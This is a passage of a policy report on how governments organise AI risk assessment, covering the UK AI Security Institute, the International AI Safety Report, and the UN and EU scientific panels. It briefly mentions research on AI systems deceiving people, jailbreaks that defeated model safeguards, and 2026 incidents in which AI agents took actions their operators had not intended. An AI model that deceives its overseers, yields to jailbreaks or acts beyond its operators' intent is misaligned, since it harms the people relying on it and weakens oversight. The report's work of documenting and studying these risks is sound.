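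The taskforce had senior security officials on its own board. This mattered because a test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon is only useful if its designers know which steps attackers find hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. Gladstone, by contrast, had to get it from workshops with American weapons specialists.

### Recruiting researchers

Hogarth promised to measure progress by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience. The third progress report (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*) was the last to give that total, and the *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024) gave only a headcount. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the progress reports.

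| Date | Technical researchers | Years of experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | – |
| 7 September 2023 | – | over 50 | 6 |
| 30 October 2023 | – | 150 | 11 |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | 168 | over 20 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – | – |

The department went from one specialist to a team in a few months, which is fast for any civil service. The team's total years of experience are hard to interpret. The total mixes headcount with seniority, so ten people with five years each count the same as two people with 25 each. It also rises without new hires, since a team of 20 adds about four years every ten weeks.

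Hogarth never defined "frontier AI" experience either. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 technical researchers, they averaged just over seven years each. That goes back to late 2016, before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The count must therefore include a good deal of general machine learning. Such experience is valuable, but it differs from testing large language models for dangerous abilities, which hardly anyone had done for long in 2023. It is also unclear whether part-time professors' years of experience were counted in full.

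Officials would do better to measure an in-house team by how many models it has tested before release and how many faults it has found. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the taskforce's successor with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through such testing.

Recruitment was the hardest problem. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, Hogarth wrote that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and that the leading companies also attracted people through their prestige and the chance to learn there. He added, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The team advertised for engineers as well as scientists. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that one post involved building software for the researchers where nothing on the market was good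 enough.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the Taskforce's successor still offers lower salaries than the private sector, although they think it has been good at bringing technical talent into government.

The taskforce could offer recruits more than a mission. Its researchers could work on models that had not been released to the public, and it helped the department and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of the specialised chips that AI research needs. Few universities could match that. If the companies closed off access to their models, the team would lose both the models it tests and one of its ways to attract recruits.

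### Part-time professors and secondees

Some recruits didn't have to give up their jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the Bletchley summit and returned to academia and AI safety advocacy after about six months. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had founded to develop new ways of governing technology, and worked on tests of how models affect society. The first progress report uses the word "secondment" only for Siddarth and Huang.

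In a typical UK secondment, the home organisation remains the employer and keeps paying the salary, and the department refunds some or all of it. This can get round civil service pay scales because the researcher stays on their existing salary. It also means that someone testing AI models for the government could be paid by a company that makes them. The sponsor should find out who will pay for the secondment before agreeing to anything else.

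Under UK copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees write at work, and the Crown owns what its officers and servants write in the course of their duties. A secondee is employed outside government but takes instructions from it, so the secondment agreement should state who owns the reports, code and test questions. It should also list any existing work the researcher brings.

A government team's own research can quickly become hard to distinguish from its partners' work. Hogarth's second report listed, among recent publications by "our research team and partners", a project in which the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a chatbot's rules. It wasn't a government study, and Anthropic was one of the companies whose models the taskforce was preparing to test.

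Academics need to publish, and a ban on publishing would put off many of the people the UK wanted. But the results may reveal a company's secrets or help an attacker, and official secrets law can bind researchers on secondment as well as permanent officials. A workable compromise is a fixed review period during which the department can ask for specific deletions. The researcher should get the permitted grounds for deletion in writing, because officials could easily start treating embarrassing findings as sensitive. Government researchers can publish in ordinary journals. The AI Security Institute's large study of how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*.

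The government's business appointment rules restrict the outside jobs that officials can take for up to two years after leaving, and the taskforce said that these rules would cover all its appointments. In general, though, they don't restrict a secondee who goes back to the lending organisation and stays there. That exception does little harm when a professor returns to a university, but it could do more when an engineer returns to an AI company after studying a competitor's unreleased model. Only the secondment agreement or a separate confidentiality agreement can deal with that risk.

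Borrowed staff may also leave sooner. In October 2023, the taskforce announced that it had recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence. By February 2024, Chowdhury and the team had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that she could continue her other projects. Leung, who had left OpenAI, became chief technology officer in May 2024 and vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two cases are weak evidence, but a sponsor that relies on part-time staff should plan for replacements.

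Governments can also avoid competing with company salaries by lending each other staff. In May 2024, the UK and Canada agreed to open secondment routes between their AI safety institutes.

### Partner organisations

The taskforce relied on outside organisations for some of its expertise. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and its project leader, Heidy Khlaaf, had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on catastrophic risks. Apollo Research studied how people might lose control of an AI system, including through deception by the system. Later partners included FutureHouse and Pattern Labs, which helped build the tests.

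Like the EU AI Office's six lots, this spread the work among specialists, and the taskforce had its own researchers to judge and combine the results.

The arrangements were less transparent than the EU's tender, however. In his reports, Hogarth calls all these organisations partners and gives neither prices nor terms, so a reader can't tell a paid contractor from an informal collaborator. Christiano, an adviser to the taskforce, had also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, which was one of the taskforce's first partners. Some ties like this were probably unavoidable with so few specialists in the field, but the taskforce could have explained how it handled this one.

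### Who wrote the October 2023 papers

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the government published three linked papers on frontier AI. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote the main discussion paper, on capabilities and risks, with comments from outside AI researchers. The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, wrote the second. It set out scenarios for 2030, based partly on discussions with specialists from industry, universities and civil society. The third covered security risks up to 2025 and drew on assessments by the intelligence agencies. Hogarth called it an "unusual decision" to publish material that had been classified.

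The outside experts advised on the papers but did not write them, and officials decided what to do with their comments. The papers carry the names of departments, so it is hard to know which specialist would defend a particular claim. This is a drawback compared with Gladstone's report, which had three named authors, one of whom was questioned about it.

The taskforce's most distinctive contribution to the summit was a set of ten-minute live demonstrations on the first day, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Its researchers had their first results ready within five months of Hogarth's arrival, while Gladstone took thirteen months to deliver its final report. A demonstration is much narrower than a 247-page study, and it shows that something can happen but not how likely it is.

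### From taskforce to institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in October 2023 that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. In Hogarth's words, its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

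Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield became research directors in early 2024. That April, the institute tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safety training, could defeat their safeguards. It also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes now use it.

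In February 2025, the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The science secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) added that these risks had always been the team's priorities, and that its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

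The word "always" overstated the case. Siddarth and Huang had joined to design social evaluations, Chowdhury was an expert on social harms, and Hogarth's February 2024 list of testing areas included effects on individuals and society. Some of that work survived, as the persuasion study shows. But ministers changed the team's purpose, which they could not have done with a report that an outside author had already delivered.

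A permanent team's biggest advantage is that it can repeat its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. In late 2023, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later they completed 50%, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could finish tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience. A single commissioned study would have produced only one of these percentages, and officials need both to decide how urgently to act.

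Later tests suggest that the pace has increased. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The institute also found that two leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly the time ministers have to prepare before a capability becomes freely available.

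Testing AI systems carries risks that reviewing published research doesn't. Narayan's statement covered several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic reported some, and the institute reported one of its own. A government that builds a testing team therefore has to secure the team's experiments as carefully as it expects companies to secure theirs.

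By 2025, the institute had more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for it, more than the taskforce's entire initial budget. The same package, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits won't go to the institute, but a government that accepts gifts on this scale may find it harder to be tough on the donors.

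An in-house team answers to Parliament through ministers, though MPs have found this slower than they would like. In September, Byrne, who chairs the committee that oversees the department, complained to the institute's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The date then proposed fell when MPs were away. Institute staff gave evidence on 13 October, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

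### Access to models

All this testing depends on the companies' consent. In June 2023, several of them promised the taskforce "early and deeper access" to their models. At Bletchley that November, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. By the following spring, the institute had tested its first unreleased model.

Neither promise came with much detail. "Access" might mean using a finished model for a few days before launch with all its safeguards on, or spending weeks with a version that has none, which is far more useful for finding out what a determined attacker could do. A promise about testing before release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. And companies don't have to delay a launch if the testers find a problem or need more time.

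In May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about press reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee said it wanted the next government to name any developer that failed to submit its models. Hogarth had written that month of "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true, since a company can cooperate on one model and withhold another.

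The Labour government that took office in July 2024 agreed that the UK needed binding rules for the most powerful models. It promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. This would have been meant to strengthen voluntary cooperation, not replace it. By November 2026, the institute still had no power to make a company hand over a model.

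The weakness became obvious on 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British testers. The institute regained access after 17 days, but the models had been on sale for longer than that.

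MPs had already been asking about the government's approach to AI regulation. On 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that any action will follow when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

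A right to test models would not be enough by itself. The MPs also found insufficient controls on models that companies run internally before release, no mandatory reporting of incidents and no power to restrict or halt a launch. Without that power, a company could still release a model that the institute had proved dangerous. The committee also wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. That would let the institute remain a research body and leave enforcement to others.

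A British law probably would not have helped in September. The committee itself noted that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and that would probably work on a company that was merely reluctant, but a company under pressure from the White House might launch in Britain later instead. The law would still be worth having because reluctant companies are the more common problem, but it can't replace an agreement with Washington.

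Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead think the institute should depend less on early access and do more to set testing standards, support British testing firms and research neglected problems such as how to trace the actions of AI agents. These changes would make it harder for another government to stop the institute's work. They would also move the institute further from its original job, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that part of their plan would need a political decision to widen its remit.

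### The US institute at NIST

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute shortly after the British one, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In April 2024, the two governments signed an agreement to make their testing compatible. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release.

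The Trump administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told the centre to evaluate foreign AI systems and gave it a task the British institute had not been given, which was to resist foreign regulation that the department considered a burden on American companies.

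By October 2026, the centre had the longer name under which it worked with Scale AI on the DualChem benchmark. It is no longer the only US body with a claim to test frontier models, and it may not be the most powerful. The director of the National Security Agency controls the classified cyber assessments, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the request to keep new models from the British.

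American testing also relies heavily on voluntary cooperation. In October 2026, the White House and leading AI companies released a joint commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation. But a request from the White House carries more weight with an American company than one from London, as the British institute found out in September.

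## Appointing an expert panel: the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

A panel that reviews published research doesn't need a company's permission. The White House's request in September 2026 kept new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, but it could not have stopped the International AI Safety Report, even though the institute houses the report's secretariat. A panel depends more on government backing and on readers' trust that the experts decided what to write.

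### How the UK set up the International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries backed the idea of the report at Bletchley, and the UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio was already advising the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce.

The rules came out in February 2024. The UK government said it had drawn on best practice in similar efforts such as the IPCC, but it left out the IPCC's step in which governments approve the summary.

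The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, gives the chair, Bengio, the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. He also appoints a group of senior advisers and chairs the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. The panel should meet at least twice for each report.

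The secretariat recruits the writers on the chair's behalf, convenes the panel, compiles its comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises the chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

If panel members disagree about the content, the chair and secretariat try to find a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

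This procedure is quick, and no government can hold up the report by refusing to agree. It also relies heavily on one person's judgement, and it gives the secretariat more influence than its administrative title suggests, since whoever collates the comments can affect which ones the chair takes seriously. The UK government's page for the 2025 edition says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This overstates the report's independence, because companies and governments commented on the drafts, though they couldn't force changes.

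The rules don't cover money, including whether the chair and the writers receive a fee and who would pay it. The UK pays its own institute's staff. The Crown owns the finished report, but anyone can reuse it under an open licence. A government that copies these rules should add a paragraph on fees, because readers will ask about them.

### One edition from start to finish

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025, and one of the main tasks was to settle the scope. Bengio and colleagues name two advisers who helped the chair during this phase. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, led a team of three chapter leads and 28 other writers.

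Most of the writers came from universities and research non-profits. None listed a frontier AI company as their affiliation, but one worked for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body funded by the same UK department that runs the AI Security Institute.

The reviewers included 24 senior advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make products that the report assesses. At least five of the civil society organisations, among them the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment, also had someone on the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it means that colleagues of the writers did some of the outside review.

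The government nominees listed in the UK government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report* include Canada's chief science adviser, France's national coordinator for AI, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chief technology officer of Sony. A civil servant on the panel may read a draft with national policy in mind, while a professor may never have spoken to the minister who nominated them. The UK government also asks all the nominees to promote the findings at home, which gives the report a contact in each participating country.

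The secretariat had 14 named staff, nine at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. This split gives the chair some help that doesn't depend on the British government, although it brings the secretariat closer to the chair.

The team published the report on 3 February 2026, about a year after planning began and shortly before a summit in India. That is fast for an international assessment, but AI changes quickly, so the team had also published two brief updates since the previous edition.

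### What changed between editions, and who left

| Edition | Experts involved | Who nominated the advisory panel | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full report, January 2025 | 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Paris |
| Second report, February 2026 | over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | New Delhi |

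The figures in the first row come from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects economic data, joined for the first full report and supplied research for the second. The second report includes more specific scenarios and forecasts.

The biggest change in content was a narrower scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as the dangers of the most advanced systems. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues limited the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. One reason they gave was to complement the UN's new panel, which has a much wider brief.

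The United States was the only country missing from the list in the final 2026 report, although its nominee in July 2025 had been Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the published one. It is unclear whether officials disliked the content or were simply leaving international arrangements, as they had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

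The American exit did less damage than it might have because governments did not have to approve the report's text. If they had, the US could have demanded changes or blocked it. The report came out on time, and companies based in the US still reviewed it. The main loss is in reach, because the government with the most influence over frontier developers no longer has a nominee whose job includes promoting the findings.

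Other parts of the arrangement have changed less than planned. The 2024 rules applied only to the first report and called for a review before any others. The rules are in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, but its update log shows only a new list of panel members in July 2025. The UK had also agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found it a long-term international home. A year later, the secretariat was still in London and Montreal.

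### How the UN created its panel

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, but took another eleven months to settle its terms. Tony Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the main dispute was over government influence. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

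The UN General Assembly adopted its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The scientific panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its remit excludes military uses of AI.

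Anyone could apply to join the UN scientific panel for five weeks from 25 September 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres sent a list of 40 names to the General Assembly in early February 2026.

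Such lists often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China.

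The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so countries could not vote against a single name. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The US voted against the list, which included two Americans, both university professors. They kept their seats because members serve in a personal capacity.

The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the US, China and Germany. Their backgrounds, listed on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, are much more varied than those of the International AI Safety Report's writing team. The panel includes a philosopher of technology, a specialist in children's rights online and a physicist who studies radiation in space. Oweke notes that four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

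On 3 March 2026, the panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and has spent much of her career working on disinformation.

### Staff and money at the UN

Under the founding resolution, the secretary-general had to support the panel "within existing resources", so the UN had to borrow staff and look for donors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and says it could not have done its job without their help. The resolution requires such contributions to be public, but the list doesn't give amounts. Donors became a contentious issue in September, when Ahmed reported on the panel's ties to people who had financed AI companies.

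Panel members are unpaid. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warns that this could make it harder to recruit experts from poorer countries, whose employers may have little money to spare. The large number of applications suggests that candidates were easy to find, but keeping members active for three years alongside a full teaching load could be much harder.

According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. They preferred to draw on experts from across the UN system. The secretariat has 21 named people from seven UN bodies, but the head of the digital office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates it.

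Three of them help with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel for the content of the text, while the United Nations University handles their employment, an arrangement that other sponsors could copy. This doesn't remove every pressure, but the drafters don't work for an official who might object to what they write. The secretariat can't direct the scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings.

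### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. In that time the members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to an automatic UN transcript of the launch, Ressa said they had written the text in about a month and a half and included figures up to May.

The report covers seven subject areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights and child safety. According to its section on concentration, the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The report also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This is a good argument for the panel, since a government without its own testers has few other sources of help.

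Ressa described the text as "the minimum we all agree on". She said that 40 people from different countries had to agree on the wording and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence. The report makes a slightly weaker claim, that it represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point.

Because it worked quickly, the panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, whereas drafts of the International AI Safety Report had gone to dozens of organisations. The word "preliminary" matters for this reason. The next annual report, due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of how the panel works when it has more time.

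The panel has also been slow to explain how it settles disagreements. When the General Assembly appointed the members, the UK urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. The preliminary report describes the panel's meetings but not how it resolves disputes. The British-run report has been more open about this than the UN one.

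### The two panels compared

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN panel, July 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Governments involved | 29 nominated advisers | 117 voted for the members |
| Authors | Chair and 33 writers | 40 members |
| Who chose them | UK chose the chair, who chose the writers | Secretary-general proposed them, General Assembly appointed them |
| Time taken | About a year from the start of planning | Under four months from the first meeting |
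| Named secretariat staff | 14, at two institutes | 21, from seven UN bodies |
| Final say on the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |

The UN took 21 months to get from its decision in principle to its panel's first report, while the UK and Bengio took just over six months to get from the Bletchley summit to an interim report. The UN panel looks faster only when measured from its first meeting. A sponsor that needs an answer soon should therefore start with a single government and a trusted chair, but one that wants most of the world to accept the answer should expect the founding terms to take a year or more.

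Once a panel exists, it can produce a report quickly. The UN panel, for example, needed no new resolution or appointments for its September brief on the Hugging Face breach.

The UN panel also depends less on any one sponsor. The UK chose the International AI Safety Report's chair, employs most of its secretariat and owns its copyright, and questions about the report still go to a British government email address. If a future British government lost interest, the report could end within months. The UN panel's members have fixed terms and its mandate comes from the whole General Assembly, although a few donors could still weaken it by withdrawing their money. The panel is also less secure than a permanent body because the Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference at a review in 2027.

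### One person at the head of both

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are also involved in both, as senior advisers to the report and members of the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, appeared on the July 2025 list as India's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel. Gill, who now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the same list.

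Some of this follows advice that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gave before the UN panel existed. It proposed that the UK-led report and a future UN process share advisers, experts or staff, which would give the UN technical depth and might give the report political legitimacy. But it warned that linking the two too closely could slow or compromise the report and make the UN process less inclusive.

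The best argument for a shared chair is practical. The UN panel's forty members, who had mostly never worked together, produced a report in under four months, and it must have helped that one co-chair, Bengio, had already led three editions of a similar one. He can also stop the two teams from duplicating each other's work, which was also the aim of the 2026 edition's narrower scope. The UN panel's members elected him, so the British government did not impose its choice on them.

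However, two reports are more useful if they can reach different conclusions. Both warn of an "evidence dilemma" and stress how hard it is to keep control of advanced systems. A minister who reads both may conclude that two independent groups reached the same view, when Bengio had a leading role in each. If he is wrong about something important, both reports could contain the same mistake.

This matters more because Bengio's views are controversial. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." Bengio has become more outspoken. On 21 September 2026, the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach avoided both predicting a severe loss of control and treating the uncertainty as reassuring. Two days later, Bengio told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that they faced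 "an unprecedented threat". A scientist is entitled to say so, and the brief's findings gave cause for alarm. But at the July launch Bengio had warned that making policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and an audience can't easily separate a co-chair's speech from the panel's findings.

Both panels have checks on Bengio's influence. At the UN, Ressa's position is equal to his, and 38 other members also have a say. His formal power is much greater on the International AI Safety Report, but its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan and its writers include Sayash Kapoor. Both are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. They can argue their case in the drafting, but they can't overrule the chair.

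The arrangement made sense in 2026, when the UN panel had to start from nothing. It will be harder to justify once the panel has its own procedures and staff. Shared advisers could then provide most of the coordination, and the International AI Safety Report could appoint someone else. A good time to do this would be when the report moves to a long-term home, if the governments agree on one.

### The EU's panel with a legal role

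The European Union's AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts to help the European Commission's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The panel's warnings can start an investigation. The Commission selects the members, and a regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60, with renewable two-year terms. Because the panel is a standing body, the Commission can consult it without commissioning a new study each time.

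The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning with the relevant facts, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents from the company or have the model tested, and it can choose the testers from the panel. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. Neither the UN panel nor Bengio's team can compel a company to provide information.

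The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, the same threshold as the top tier in Gladstone's illustrative scheme. The panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below that threshold, and the Commission can then apply the stricter rules to it.

The panel can issue an alert, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it. An alert could still do a company serious harm, so the law requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under that rule, the UN panel members who work for large technology companies could not serve on the EU panel. This reduces conflicts of interest, but it also excludes people with recent experience inside the companies, including some of the best-qualified candidates.

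## Setting the question and the limits of the answer

The EU's scientific panel must answer a narrow legal question before it sends an alert, but most AI risk studies address a much looser question. In the mandate, the sponsor either specifies which harms count, what evidence to use, whether to make recommendations and when to finish, or leaves these choices to the authors. These choices strongly influence the kind of report the sponsor receives.

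| | US State Department public notice, 2022 | UK taskforce announcements, 2023 | International AI Safety Report rules, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Proliferation and security risks, deliberate or accidental, including misalignment | None named in April; cyber and biological threats by September | Risks of advanced AI, with the scope left to the chair | Risks, opportunities and impacts, except military uses |
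| Evidence | Not specified | The team's own tests | Existing literature | Existing research |
| Recommendations | Not mentioned | Not restricted | Barred | "Non-prescriptive" |
| Deadline | Not specified | Public-service pilots in six months; later, the November summit | Second and fourth quarters of 2024 | Once a year, for a UN meeting |

### A question about risk and an answer about law

The U.S. Department of State asked for an assessment, and Gladstone delivered a plan for a regulator, a licensing system and new international law. The public notice refers applicants to section II of the full solicitation for the scope of work, and it is unclear whether that scope included recommendations.

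The recommendations probably didn't surprise the sponsor. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the U.S. Department of State had commissioned "an assessment of that risk set", but also that weapons specialists from across the government had tried to find faults in the recommendations, so officials knew that Gladstone was writing some. The same office has since asked openly for similar proposals. Its 2026 notice on molecular models, which are AI systems for designing chemicals and proteins, lists "proposals for institutional mechanisms" among the possible deliverables.

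The bigger mismatch was between Gladstone's plan and its sponsor's powers. According to Time, the bureau wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. It didn't need a licensing agency to decide that, and only Congress could create one. Of the plan's five lines of effort, only the last is mainly diplomacy, which is the State Department's job.

The department's International Security Advisory Board, which also studied AI and nonproliferation, gave advice that the department could start on without waiting for a new law. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reports that the board recommended that the department work with the intelligence agencies to detect weapons programmes early, using big data and machine learning.

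A sponsor can also make the opposite mistake and rule out answers in advance. The 2026 notice describes successful safeguards as "minimally burdensome", and officials planned to advise the authors so that their work stayed in line with the administration's priorities. A researcher who found that only a burdensome safeguard works would struggle to fit that result into the expected outcomes. A sponsor can reasonably prefer less burdensome safeguards, but it should apply that preference after the study, when it knows what each option would achieve.

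### Which harms count

The UK taskforce's mission changed twice in five months. The UK government's April 2023 announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was about British capabilities and the "broad adoption" of safe foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the money would go on infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first public-service pilots were expected within six months.

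By June, safety research had become the priority, although the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* still included a promise to seize AI's "extraordinary opportunities". In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce described its mission as evaluating risk at the frontier. Its progress report did not mention the pilots, which were due in October.

Narrowing the mission was wise, because a team responsible for getting public services to use AI has a reason not to conclude that AI is dangerous. But the taskforce announced the change through a new name and a progress report, without explaining who would take over the earlier promises. Readers therefore had to work out which mandate applied before they could judge the team against it.

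The UN's governments set a firmer limit by excluding military AI. This probably made agreement easier, but it is awkward for a technology with both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal gang, a company's security team or an army, and the UN panel cannot consider the army's use. The panel does cover benefits as well as risks, including uses in health, education and agriculture. Authors who have to study the benefits are less likely to overlook what people would lose under a restriction.

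The UK government let the chair of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio, decide its scope. He could therefore drop bias, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition without asking governments for a new mandate, and he did so after what he called extensive consultation. This arrangement allows quick decisions, which are useful in this field, but it also lets the person responsible for the report's findings change which risks it covers.

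### Evidence and deadlines

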